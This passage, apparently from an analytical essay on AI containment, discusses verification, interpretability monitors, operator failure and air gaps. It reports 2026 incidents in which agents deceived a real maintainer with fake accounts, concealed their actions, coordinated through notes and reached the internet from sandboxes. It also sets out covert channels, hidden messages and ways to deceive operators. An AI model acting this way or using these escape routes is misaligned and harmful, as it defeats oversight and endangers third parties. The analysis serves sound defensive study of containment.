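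A proof establishes only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof checker can't determine whether the mathematical model matches the real program, or whether the theorem expresses what people wanted. They work for a company that sells verification, but their examples are convincing. Researchers gave one AI system a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system translated it into formal language but restricted *x* to natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

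Such mistakes are common. In one benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI-written models of real software scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the software's code. In another study, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The proof software could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original.

An operator who lets the AI write the theorem must read it carefully, which brings back some of the exposure she was trying to avoid. If she writes it herself, she has to think of every requirement that matters. For example, the theorem about the hourly limit is satisfied by a pump that never gives the drug, and by one that gives the correct dose on the previous patient's schedule.

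Programmers call this second kind of fault a logic bug, because the software breaks a rule that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. It compares four ways of using language models to find them and reports that the simplest worked best. That is useful for ordinary software, but an expert cannot inspect a language model line by line, as they could a small program. An operator who used one to check a contained AI would need some reason to trust the model doing the checking.

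Automatic checking also leaves the AI some influence whenever more than one answer would pass. If the hospital asked for a new pump program and 1,024 different programs satisfied the theorem, the AI's choice among them would carry 10 bits of information. For real software, far more programs would be acceptable, and the hospital would install whichever one the AI picked. Learning only whether a proof passes, without anyone reading the proof, is much safer, but it is useful only to someone who already has the program or conjecture being checked.

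Most tasks for which people might want a very capable adviser have no such checker. A drug or other treatment that an oracle recommends would need trials in people. No small program can determine whether a research plan is wise, whether a treaty would hold, or whether another AI is safe to release. People have to judge these answers themselves, or try them and see what happens.

### Reading the model's internals

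Researchers in *interpretability* try to find out what a model is doing from its internal activity, long lists of numbers called activations. If this worked well, an operator could learn that the AI was hiding a flaw in the pump program without relying on the AI's own account of the review.

The need for it is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the pump example, the operator who reads everything might therefore still find no mention of the flaw that the AI left out.

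Some methods look for one particular pattern. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is when a model cheats to score well on a task. The company built small detectors that pick up this signal while the model works. Such a detector suits a black box fairly well, because the operator can receive an alarm without reading anything the AI wrote.

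Other methods turn the activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

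The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, so the researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods. The descriptions also run to several sentences and depend on the AI's thoughts, so for containment they count as output, as logs do.

No method yet fully explains what a large model is doing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Henry quotes the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey says the company now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

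Even a fairly accurate monitor would leave operators with a lot to read. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves something dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of those tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10,000 tasks, it would raise about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.9 real alarms. Someone would have to read the records of what the AI did to find out which alarms are real.

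## Operators who err, are deceived or help on purpose

An operator who sees about 100 false alarms for every real one may stop reading them carefully or switch the monitor off, even if nobody persuades her to. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* warns that developers could ignore or disable tripwires that seem to go off for no reason. Its discussion of human factors also covers stress, ideology, espionage and actions that only look harmless. Keeping the AI's arguments away from operators helps with some of these failures, does nothing about others, and makes a few of them more likely.

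### Mistakes and workarounds

An operator makes a mistake when she does something she didn't intend, such as copying the wrong folder to a drive that leaves the building. Babcock and colleagues expect the high stakes of work on an advanced AI to cause stress and therefore mistakes. High stakes may also make people check their work more often, so the overall effect is unclear. Isolation can't prevent these mistakes and can keep people from noticing them. If an operator gives the AI access to the wrong part of a computer, the logs will probably record it, but nobody reads the logs in a strict black-box design.

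In a workaround, the operator knowingly breaks a rule to get her work done. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* describes a container that is usable until a researcher hits a limitation and breaks something critical to security to get past it. This could happen because the container doesn't work with the researchers' usual tools or is too tedious to set up. Stricter isolation gives people more reason to work around it. Someone who waits all day for a one-bit answer will be tempted to open a second channel, perhaps just to find out why the last answer was "no".

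Office workers already do something similar with ordinary AI tools. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on records from almost a hundred organisations, found that 67% of people using AI services on company devices did so through non-company accounts. Unapproved AI use was the third most common non-malicious insider action that data-protection software detected. Employees most often uploaded source code, and 3.2% of the violations involved research or technical documents. Operators guarding a dangerous AI would probably take more care, but these employees sent out material their employers wanted to keep in, apparently mostly for convenience.

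### Approving one thing and getting another

An operator who is determined never to release the AI can still release it unknowingly. She might approve what looks like a routine software update, for instance, without realizing that it will let the AI out. Her opinion about release hasn't changed, so a test of her resolve would not have predicted the failure. The rules of the AI-box games excluded tricks like this. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2017 that the games gave some evidence about deliberate release, but that nobody had explored how an AI might get people to open a container by accident.

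They also point out that the action that frees an AI may look unrelated to the AI, particularly to someone who doesn't understand what plugging in a device can do. This weakens their reassurance that developers need to screen and train only a few people. An electrician who can reach the cables needs some of the same training, even if he never reads the AI's output.

Security specialists distinguish two ways of deceiving staff. In phishing, the attacker sends a message and waits for someone to act on it. In pretexting, the attacker invents a situation, builds trust and responds to the victim's doubts as they arise, often by phone. Verizon reports that 16% of breaches began with phishing and 6% with pretexting. It adds that the two need different training. Staff can learn to check who sent an email, but help desk workers have to learn when to refuse help. In simulated attacks, the median success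 rate by phone and text message was 40% higher than by email.

A contained AI that can only send one-way messages is limited to something like phishing, while a conversation also allows pretexting. Ending conversations would remove the more adaptable method but leave the one that is more common in the breach records. However, we can't judge how well a method works per attempt from how common it is, because attackers can easily send phishing messages to thousands of people.

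A better safeguard is for operators to approve actions based on a description that the AI didn't write. If the AI asks to install an update, a separate program can list the files that would change and the permissions they would gain. The operator then judges that list instead of the AI's account of the update. She can still misread the list, and the program can have faults, but the AI can no longer deceive her just by saying that the update is routine.

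### Bribes, threats and convictions

Some operators might understand what they are approving and approve it anyway. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* mentions that a capable AI could make compelling offers or threats. Isolation works well here because the AI has no way to bribe operators if it can't send them messages.

People outside the laboratory can bribe or threaten an operator. Babcock and colleagues expect a laboratory with a working prototype to attract spies, who can approach an operator at home. A rival company might pay her for a copy of the AI, or a criminal might threaten her family. Good pay makes a bribe less tempting but does little against a threat. BoMAI's designers proposed sealing the operator in a room during each episode, but outsiders can still reach her once she goes home.

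An operator's superiors can also put pressure on her. A manager who has promised a customer results by Friday may tell her to skip a check, and she will see this as an ordinary work instruction with no AI involved. Operators need a way to refuse such orders without losing their jobs, which depends more on company rules than on computer security.

An operator might also release the AI out of conviction, believing that it is suffering or that no company should own it. Lemoine, the Google engineer, came to his view of LaMDA by talking to it, but someone could arrive at the same view from books or public debate before her first day at work. Shutting off the AI's output wouldn't change her mind, and might even help her keep her belief, since she would see nothing of the AI that could contradict it.

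### What breach records say about people

Nobody has records of operators releasing dangerous AIs, so the nearest figures come from ordinary information security. Verizon examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which data reached someone who wasn't authorised to have it, from October 2024 to November 2025 in organisations across 145 countries. People played a part in 62% of the breaches, up slightly from 60% the year before.

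The security company DomainTools reproduces a breakdown of this broad "human element" category from the previous year's edition, based on 10,798 breaches. Misuse of passwords and other credentials featured in 32%, deception or other social pressure in 23%, errors in 14%, and people running harmful software in 7%, with some breaches in more than one group. Some of the credential misuse probably also involved deception. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Verizon's analysts said that a great deal of credential theft happens through phishing, but that they often can't prove how the attackers got the credentials.

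SANS also reports that the human-element figure has left out malicious insiders since 2024. Verizon counts them separately, as misuse of privileges, which made up 3% of breaches in the 2026 edition. Miscellaneous errors made up 8%. The share of breaches that involved someone inside the organisation varied a lot by industry:

| Industry | Breaches | Involving an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 1,252 | 22% |
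| Healthcare | 1,438 | 19% |
| Finance and insurance | 1,300 | 12% |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 5% |

Most of these insiders were probably not disloyal. Verizon counts an employee who leaves sensitive documents on a plane as an insider, and it describes staff mistakes as a chronic problem in healthcare.

The 3% is a share of breaches, not the chance that an operator will betray the laboratory, so it depends heavily on how many attacks come from outside. Verizon says it has expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns, which would lower the insiders' share even if there were just as many of them. In a containment laboratory that had closed most of the routes outsiders use, by contrast, insiders would account for a larger share of the remaining breaches. The records do suggest that a laboratory that prepares only for disloyal or persuaded staff will miss mistakes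 and deception, which are more common.

### An AI that put pressure on a stranger

In July 2026, an AI tried to get a real person's approval under false pretences during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The models had to complete tasks such as finding protected data in a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the most the models could do.

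AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The news site The Record reported that these accounts posted endorsements to look like community support. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it appear harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI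 also said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier as a backup.

The incident shows that a model can try to deceive a person into approving something without being told to deceive. It doesn't test whether isolated operators can resist an AI, because the maintainer was an outsider who could read everything the accounts posted. It also wasn't a sandbox escape, since AISI had allowed the internet access. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but one refusal is little evidence of what the next maintainer would do.

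The testers made mistakes that no AI had persuaded them to make. AISI says it didn't review its policy on internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. The instructions didn't forbid deceiving people, because such a rule hadn't seemed necessary before. The testers also hadn't arranged to monitor the exercise in real time, so the alert came from general security checks afterwards.

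Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with a simulated internet. They restarted the model just before the attack from a summary of its earlier work, which they edited to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four such edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone real. Yet it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Developers would normally put such an order in the model's main instructions, where it might have worked better.

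They also built 100 simulated scenarios with other targets. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. These rates are hard to compare because the newer Claude models more often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, which may be why they held back, and GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its results were fabricated. When Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, not the harm. Such a model might do more damage where a person's approval is easier to get.

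The replays are also relevant to operators who supervise an AI by reading its reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded for bad reasons that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. Such reasoning could mislead an operator even if the AI never meant her to read it.

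### Screening and second signatures

Suppose a laboratory has 20 operators, and any one of them can release the AI. Each has a 1% chance per year of yielding, which here covers every kind of failure, from a slip to a bribe. The 1% is invented. If the operators fail independently, the chance that at least one yields in a year is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Screening operators' background, finances and loyalties before they start would lower this risk. The checks would preferably be repeated later, since people get into debt or change their minds. If screening halved each operator's chance of yielding, the total risk would fall to about 9.5%. Cutting the number of operators from 20 to 5 would lower it further, to 4.9%, even without better screening, provided that the remaining five didn't become overworked and careless. Screening is more useful against operators who take bribes or help out of conviction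 than against mistakes, which loyal people make too.

*Separation of duties* means dividing a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. One operator might write a request, a second approve it, and a technician who reports to neither of them carry it out. *Multi-party authorisation* is the rule that an action goes ahead only when several people approve it separately. If release needs the approval of two particular operators, and they fail independently, the yearly risk is

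0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

That is about 1,800 times lower than 18%. The improvement is smaller if any two of the 20 operators can sign. There are 190 possible pairs, and the chance that at least two operators yield in the same year is about 1.7%. A persuaded operator who can choose her co-signatory will choose the colleague most likely to agree, so the laboratory should assign the co-signatory, perhaps by lot for each request.

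Requiring a second person's approval doesn't protect against someone who can bypass the requirement, such as an engineer who can edit the software that counts the approvals. Shutting the AI down should need only one person, because delaying a necessary shutdown could do much more harm than losing some work to a mistaken one.

Drills could replace the invented 1% with a measured figure, at least for some failures. Babcock and colleagues suggest supervising the AI from outside in real time and testing that supervision with varied drills. A laboratory could send operators fake requests that break the rules and count how many they approve, but it is much harder to rehearse a bribe or an operator's sincere conviction that the AI should be helped.

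### When both operators read the same report

The 0.01% depends on the two operators failing independently. If the second yields half the time once the first has, the risk is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%,

which is 50 times higher, although each operator on her own is as reliable as before.

A shared source of information can easily produce a figure like that. Suppose that in one year out of 50 the AI writes a false safety report so good that each operator who reads it has a 50% chance of believing it and approving the release. In other years nobody yields. Each operator's yearly chance is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, exactly as in the earlier example. But the failures all fall in the same bad year. If *k* operators must approve and all of them read the report, the chance of release is

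0.02 × 0.5ᵏ.

| Approvals needed | Independent operators | Operators who read the same report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,600 |

Even the right-hand column may be too optimistic. If the report were good enough to convince nearly everyone, each further signature would add almost no protection. Even careful operators tend to reach the same false conclusion when they are given the same false evidence.

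Shared information increases the risk when several operators must agree to release the AI, which is the arrangement people adopt for safety. But if any one of the 20 operators could release it alone, having them all read the same report would reduce the yearly risk from 18% to about 2%, because nobody would yield in 49 years out of 50.

The fake accounts in AISI's exercise exploited the same weakness. A maintainer who sees several people endorse a change may take the endorsements for separate judgements, but one model had written them all. Using a second AI as a co-signatory could fail in a similar way. In the exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Two copies of one model also share their training, so an argument or mistake that gets past one may well get past the other.

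A laboratory can make the signatures more independent by giving each operator different evidence. One operator might read the AI's case for an action, while the other sees only the list of proposed changes and the results of a separate test. A false report from the AI then can't directly mislead them both. But if the AI also supplied the test results, the operators would still be relying on a single source.

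### Isolating operators from one another

Giving the operators different evidence helps less if they discuss a request before both have decided. The one who has read the report can repeat its argument to the other, who may trust a friend far more than she would trust a machine. Preventing such discussion stops the argument from spreading this way and keeps a senior operator's vote from influencing a junior one's. If neither operator knows who the other is, someone offering bribes has to find them both.

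This isolation works only against failures that spread from one person to another. Two operators who have never met can still believe the same false report if both read it, or make the same mistake because they learned from the same faulty manual.

Isolating operators from their colleagues also makes some problems harder to notice. Suppose the AI tells one operator that it needs a dataset to fix a fault, and tells another that it needs the same dataset for a speed test. Each story is plausible alone, and the contradiction appears only when somebody compares them. Colleagues are also well placed to notice that someone has become exhausted, frightened or unusually devoted to the AI. Cohen's suggestion of a second person who watches BoMAI's operator for signs of manipulation depends on this kind of contact.

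Isolation also slows operators down. Those who can't ask each other questions have to learn the work separately, and one who gets a refusal without an explanation may submit the same bad request again. As the delays grow, operators become more tempted to find a workaround.

A compromise is to keep the two operators apart only until they have voted. Each would record a decision and the reasons for it, and a security officer would then compare their accounts. If the officer could block an action but not approve one, an AI that deceived her could make her miss a warning sign but could not use her to supply a missing approval. She would still need enough time to read the accounts and enough authority to refuse a manager who is trying to meet a deadline.

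## What an air gap blocks and how air-gapped networks have been breached

A rule that two people must approve every release covers only the ways out that those people control. An AI with a network connection might get out without anyone's approval, so containment plans usually include an air gap, which removes that connection. Governments and companies have isolated military networks, power grids and nuclear plants this way for decades, so the air gap, unlike most parts of the containment proposal, has a public record of failures.

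### What still crosses the gap

An air gap stops a remote attacker from logging in, and it stops an AI inside from copying itself to a rented server or creating fake accounts to pressure a stranger. Anyone who wants something from the computer has to go to it or have something carried to it.

People cross an air gap every day. Operators walk in and out, and technicians bring tools and spare parts and may take a faulty disk away. Software updates arrive on drives or discs, and results leave the same way. Suppliers made the chips and wrote the software before the computer reached the room, so a hidden program may already be inside when the computer is disconnected from the network. The computer also draws electricity and gives off heat, sound and radio noise, all of which vary with the work it is doing.

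*The AGI Containment Problem*, the 2016 paper by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, lists six requirements for an AI container:

1. It blocks unintended ways in and out. Besides the internet, these include radio interference, deleted files left on a disk, and anything the AI could store during one test and read in the next.
2. It keeps logs and debugging information accurate.
3. It supports reliable tripwires, which the AI can neither remove nor study in detail.
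4. It makes every run repeatable.
5. It lets developers return the hardware to a clean state after a test. The AI must never be able to rewrite firmware, the built-in software that controls a device.
6. It prevents experiments that share hardware or run at the same time from communicating with each other.

An air gap helps with the first requirement but does almost nothing for the other five. Babcock and colleagues object that it protects neither the test data nor the test hardware. Their example is an AI that learns to play *Super Mario Brothers* for the highest possible score. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in the score field. An AI could do the same on a computer with no network, and its developers would see a record score that didn't reflect how well it plays. If the test measured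 safety instead, a false result could lead them to connect the AI to an outside system.

The paper also warns that air gaps are harder to maintain than they sound. Developers may create unintended connections while working around a technical problem, and an AI could signal to someone outside by adjusting its computation to change the computer's radio emissions. Breaches of real air gaps have mostly resembled the unintended connections, while academic researchers have concentrated on signaling through emissions.

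### Breaches on the public record

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a program that security companies discovered in 2010. It had reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, and by a common estimate it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. While it damaged the machines, it showed the plant's staff normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It spread on removable drives, and investigators later traced early infections to Iranian engineering firms, so the plant's suppliers may have carried it in.

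Two years earlier, a program called Agent.BTZ had infected classified US military networks, and removing it took about 14 months. Antipov (2026), in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, traces the infection to somebody buying flash drives at a nearby stall.

The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 malicious frameworks, or sets of cooperating programs, then known to target air-gapped networks. All were espionage tools that used USB drives to move data in and out. They had appeared over 15 years, but four came to light in the first half of 2020. According to SecurityWeek, all 17 targeted Windows computers.

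Later cases are similar. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that a group called GoldenJackal stole sensitive information from isolated government systems in Europe on at least three occasions, again using USB drives. Nobody has established who the group works for. In December 2025, the security company Zscaler found a surveillance campaign by APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) reports that removable media carried both the infection and the attackers' commands between isolated systems. Five of the campaign's six tools were new to researchers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*.

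A Japanese case may not have involved an attacker. In June 2026, CNA's *隨身碟藏中國病毒 日本自衛隊系統遭侵入1年未察覺* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that Japan's army had used a USB drive with a Chinese virus on classified systems for almost a year. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026) gives the less dramatic findings of the army's own inquiry. A soldier had brought the drive to a regional headquarters, although the rules prohibited personal drives. The headquarters registered it as official equipment during the response to the 2024 Noto earthquake. Staff used it from April 2024, including on systems isolated from the internet, and skipped the virus scan required before every use.

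The army detected the malware in February 2025. It was an old-fashioned program that only copied itself, and the inquiry found no sign that it had spread or that information had leaked. The inquiry never found out where the drive came from, and the government hasn't confirmed that the malware was Chinese.

ESET's 17 cases, plus one each for GoldenJackal, APT37 and the Japanese headquarters, make 20, and all 20 depended on media that people carried. Stuxnet and Agent.BTZ also relied on such media, but they fall within the period of ESET's survey, so adding them could count them twice.

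This result is less striking because, according to SecurityWeek, ESET included only software that set up an offline channel between the isolated network and the attacker. Such a channel almost has to run through something people carry. The survey would probably miss a supplier who had tampered with a chip. All 20 cases are also ones that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many attackers tried to cross an air gap and failed. The record is therefore good evidence of how air gaps fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

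Based on this pattern, ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports wherever possible, cleaning every drive before use, and preventing programs on removable drives from running. The Japanese headquarters already had such a rule, but its staff broke it while dealing with an earthquake.

### Signals through heat, sound and radio

Computers can leak information without anyone intending it. In 1985, the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that a receiver outside a building could reconstruct a screen's picture from its radio noise. A covert channel needs both a receiver and a program that sends information by deliberately varying something physical. Researchers have demonstrated such channels with radio waves, magnetic fields, sound, light, vibration, heat and the current in power lines.

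Researchers continue to find new ways to get data out of air-gapped computers. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) reports an October 2026 demonstration that used the power supply to USB devices, including changes in how a phone charges. As is usual in this research, the attackers' program had to be on the computer already. Something also has to pick up the signal, often from within a few metres, and many of these methods are extremely slow. In 2015, for example, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used heat to pass data between two infected computers up to 40 centimetres apart, at no more than 8 bits an hour.

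A slow covert channel is nearly useless to an AI trying to copy itself out, but it is adequate for sending a short message. Suppose the AI's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 8 bits an hour, leaking them would take more than 100 million years, but a 10-bit message would take 75 minutes. At 1,000 bits a second, the weights would still take about 250 years, while a page of 3,000 characters would take 24 seconds.

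Governments have worked on this problem for decades. The US government's standards for limiting emissions go by the name TEMPEST, and a directive called ICD 705 sets rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues noted that such protection was mainly military. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, now propose it for AI developers. Their draft includes these measures:

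| Path | Measure |
|---|---|
| Radio waves | Shielded rooms, with shielded racks for the computers that run the model |
| Power lines | Dedicated equipment that conditions the power supply |
| Sound | Soundproofed walls, floors and ceilings, and no microphones |
| Light | No cameras, and no windows unless safety codes require them |
| Phones and similar devices | No wireless devices in the room |

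Most of these measures block the signal's path or keep receivers away, so they work even if nobody has found the program sending it. For instance, the ban on wireless devices would rule out the phone in the SPECTER demonstration. The table has no measure specifically against heat, but a heat receiver would have to be almost next to the computer. Researchers are still finding new channels after decades of work, so no developer can be sure of having blocked them all.

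### An attacker that starts on the inside

The attackers in the recorded breaches began outside the air gap, and getting in seems to have been the hard part. ESET's 2024 announcement about GoldenJackal, reprinted by Version 2 (2024), describes breaching an isolated network as far more demanding than breaching one on the internet. Only APT groups, the skilled and persistent teams that usually work for states, had built frameworks for it. This is good evidence that an air gap keeps out most thieves, but it offers little reassurance about a hostile AI, which is inside from the start. The covert-channel experiments start with a program on the computer that is trying to send data out, and a hostile AI already meets that condition.

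Emissions are a smaller worry than you might expect from the number of laboratory demonstrations, because a contained AI may have nobody outside to send data to. The spies who wrote the 17 frameworks were waiting for the data and knew how to read it. The AI can't hire someone to wait nearby with an antenna, and it usually couldn't tell whether a signal had arrived.

However, the AI might find a receiver that someone else has put there. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists leaked emissions and access to air-gapped networks among the ways to attack AI developers. If a foreign intelligence service were already listening to a laboratory, an AI could try to make itself useful to the listeners. The developers wouldn't know whether anyone was listening, so shielding is still worth having.

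An AI may also know its hardware better than its operators do. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* suggests that it could adjust its computation to shape the graph of its power use, or hide messages in images it produces. The graph or image would reach people by an approved route, such as a screen or a drive, so shielding the room would not stop it. Babcock and colleagues suggest adding noise to the AI's outputs to destroy hidden messages. Adding noise is more practical for images than for computer programs, which may stop working if anything in them changes.

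The role of removable media is the finding that best applies to containing an AI. A laboratory without a network has to move more data on drives, including the AI's own work. Outside attackers have to recruit someone or get a drive into the building, but the AI wouldn't, because its operators would already be carrying its files out. The risk depends on how the receiving computer treats those files. If it only displays plain text, the main risk is to the reader. If it runs a program that the AI wrote, the AI's code is running outside the air gap.

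The Japanese case also applies to containing an AI, because it required no persuasion, bribery or skill. People under pressure used whatever drive they had, and nobody noticed the malware for ten months.

Stuxnet did its damage inside the isolated plant, without having to send anything out. An AI that controlled laboratory equipment or a power station behind an air gap could likewise do serious harm there and show false readings to the people in charge.

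### Air-gapping a data centre

A large model runs on many computers. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues expected an advanced AI to need a cluster of machines in a data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet. An air gap around the building wouldn't stop the AI from spreading between the machines inside. That would require sandboxing on each machine, and Babcock and colleagues noted that existing sandboxing methods had not been designed for such a cluster.

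The SL5 draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is the most detailed public attempt to specify an air-gapped network for AI developers. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. It means security that could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

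The draft prohibits all connections to outside networks. The isolated network may cover several sites joined by encrypted links, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure long links against attack by a state. The weights stay in *weight enclaves*, each inside a single building. Only code that the developers have tested and signed may run there. Any research experiments that an AI writes and runs take place in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

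Incoming software, images and training data go to a separate staging area for screening, since any of them could contain material designed to corrupt or manipulate an AI. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no known method reliably detects such material when a sophisticated attacker has made it.

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose again that the weights fill one terabyte, and that the developers want stealing them over the network to take at least a year. The limit would then be 1,000 / 365, or about 2.7 gigabytes a day. This would protect the weights strongly, because it works even if nobody notices the theft. But 2.7 gigabytes is about 2.7 billion characters of plain text, far more than the operators could read in a day. The AI would still have ample room to persuade its operators or pass a message to someone outside.

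Thiergart and colleagues suggest staying under the limit by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Anyone who monitors the AI by reading its reasoning would then have to do so inside the enclave. Transfers too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, and portable media featured in all 20 recorded cases. Encryption prevents a thief from reading a stolen drive, but it doesn't make the contents safe for the intended recipient to open.

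The draft is mainly about spies and thieves. It counts an AI that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, and says many of the same defences should help. This version contains no measures specifically against such an AI, but some of its general ones would still be useful, such as requiring at least two authorised people to be present in the most sensitive areas at all times.

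Air gaps are hardest to maintain around models that serve users. Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of this problem because they mainly consider a developer that uses its models to automate its own research, and such models can be valuable without serving the public. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead proposes isolated sites where trained models answer users' questions. These sites would use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. A diode can prevent anyone from sending commands back along the line that carries the answers out, but it can't make those answers safe to read.

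RAND's researchers say that developers could build these sites with proven technology. They recommend the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use, because the sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software is a particular drawback for containment because developers who find a fault in the AI or its monitor will want to correct it quickly.

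*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) also argues for air-gapped language models, but out of concern for the security and privacy of the data that organisations send to cloud services. The air gap it proposes would keep an organisation's confidential data inside its own network, whether or not the model was trying to escape.

Other standards bodies have so far asked for less. The European standards organisation ETSI has issued requirements for AI data centres, under which shared AI chips should keep users and workloads isolated from one another, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. This resembles the sixth requirement in the 2016 paper, but it isn't an air gap. In the United States, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July for the national standards agency,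 NIST, reviews threats and security gaps.

Thiergart (2025) said in a talk in May 2025 (*Security*) that the task force behind SL5 wanted US developers to be able to deploy it within three years. The draft sets a target of 2028 or 2029, and the task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It is starting with shielded buildings and specialised chips because these take years to plan and can't be added quickly. A developer that became alarmed about a model tomorrow could disconnect it in minutes, but the model would still be in an ordinary data centre, with unshielded walls and staff who carry phones and USB drives.

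## How AI agents left their test environments in 2026

In 2026, several developers found that AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, had left test environments and broken into real companies' systems. None of the environments had an air gap. Some had a narrow connection that the agents needed for their work, and others had full internet access that the testers had overlooked. The agents got out through these connections without persuading anyone to release them.

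Most of the cases began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target computer and retrieve hidden text, the flag. Developers use these exercises to measure how well a model can hack, usually with some safeguards turned off. Because the models were told to attack something, the cases are weak evidence of how often a model would attack anyone in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

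OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, many of them without internet access. The agents could install software from an internal package service, which had its own internet connection for downloading packages. OpenAI also intended most agents to work separately. Both barriers failed at the package service, where agents left notes for one another and found flaws that let them send requests to the outside.

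The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | Agents write a file of their own to the package service for the first known time. |
| May 8 | An agent whose task needs files from the internet tries to get out through the service and fails. |
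| May 12 | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the notes and going online. |
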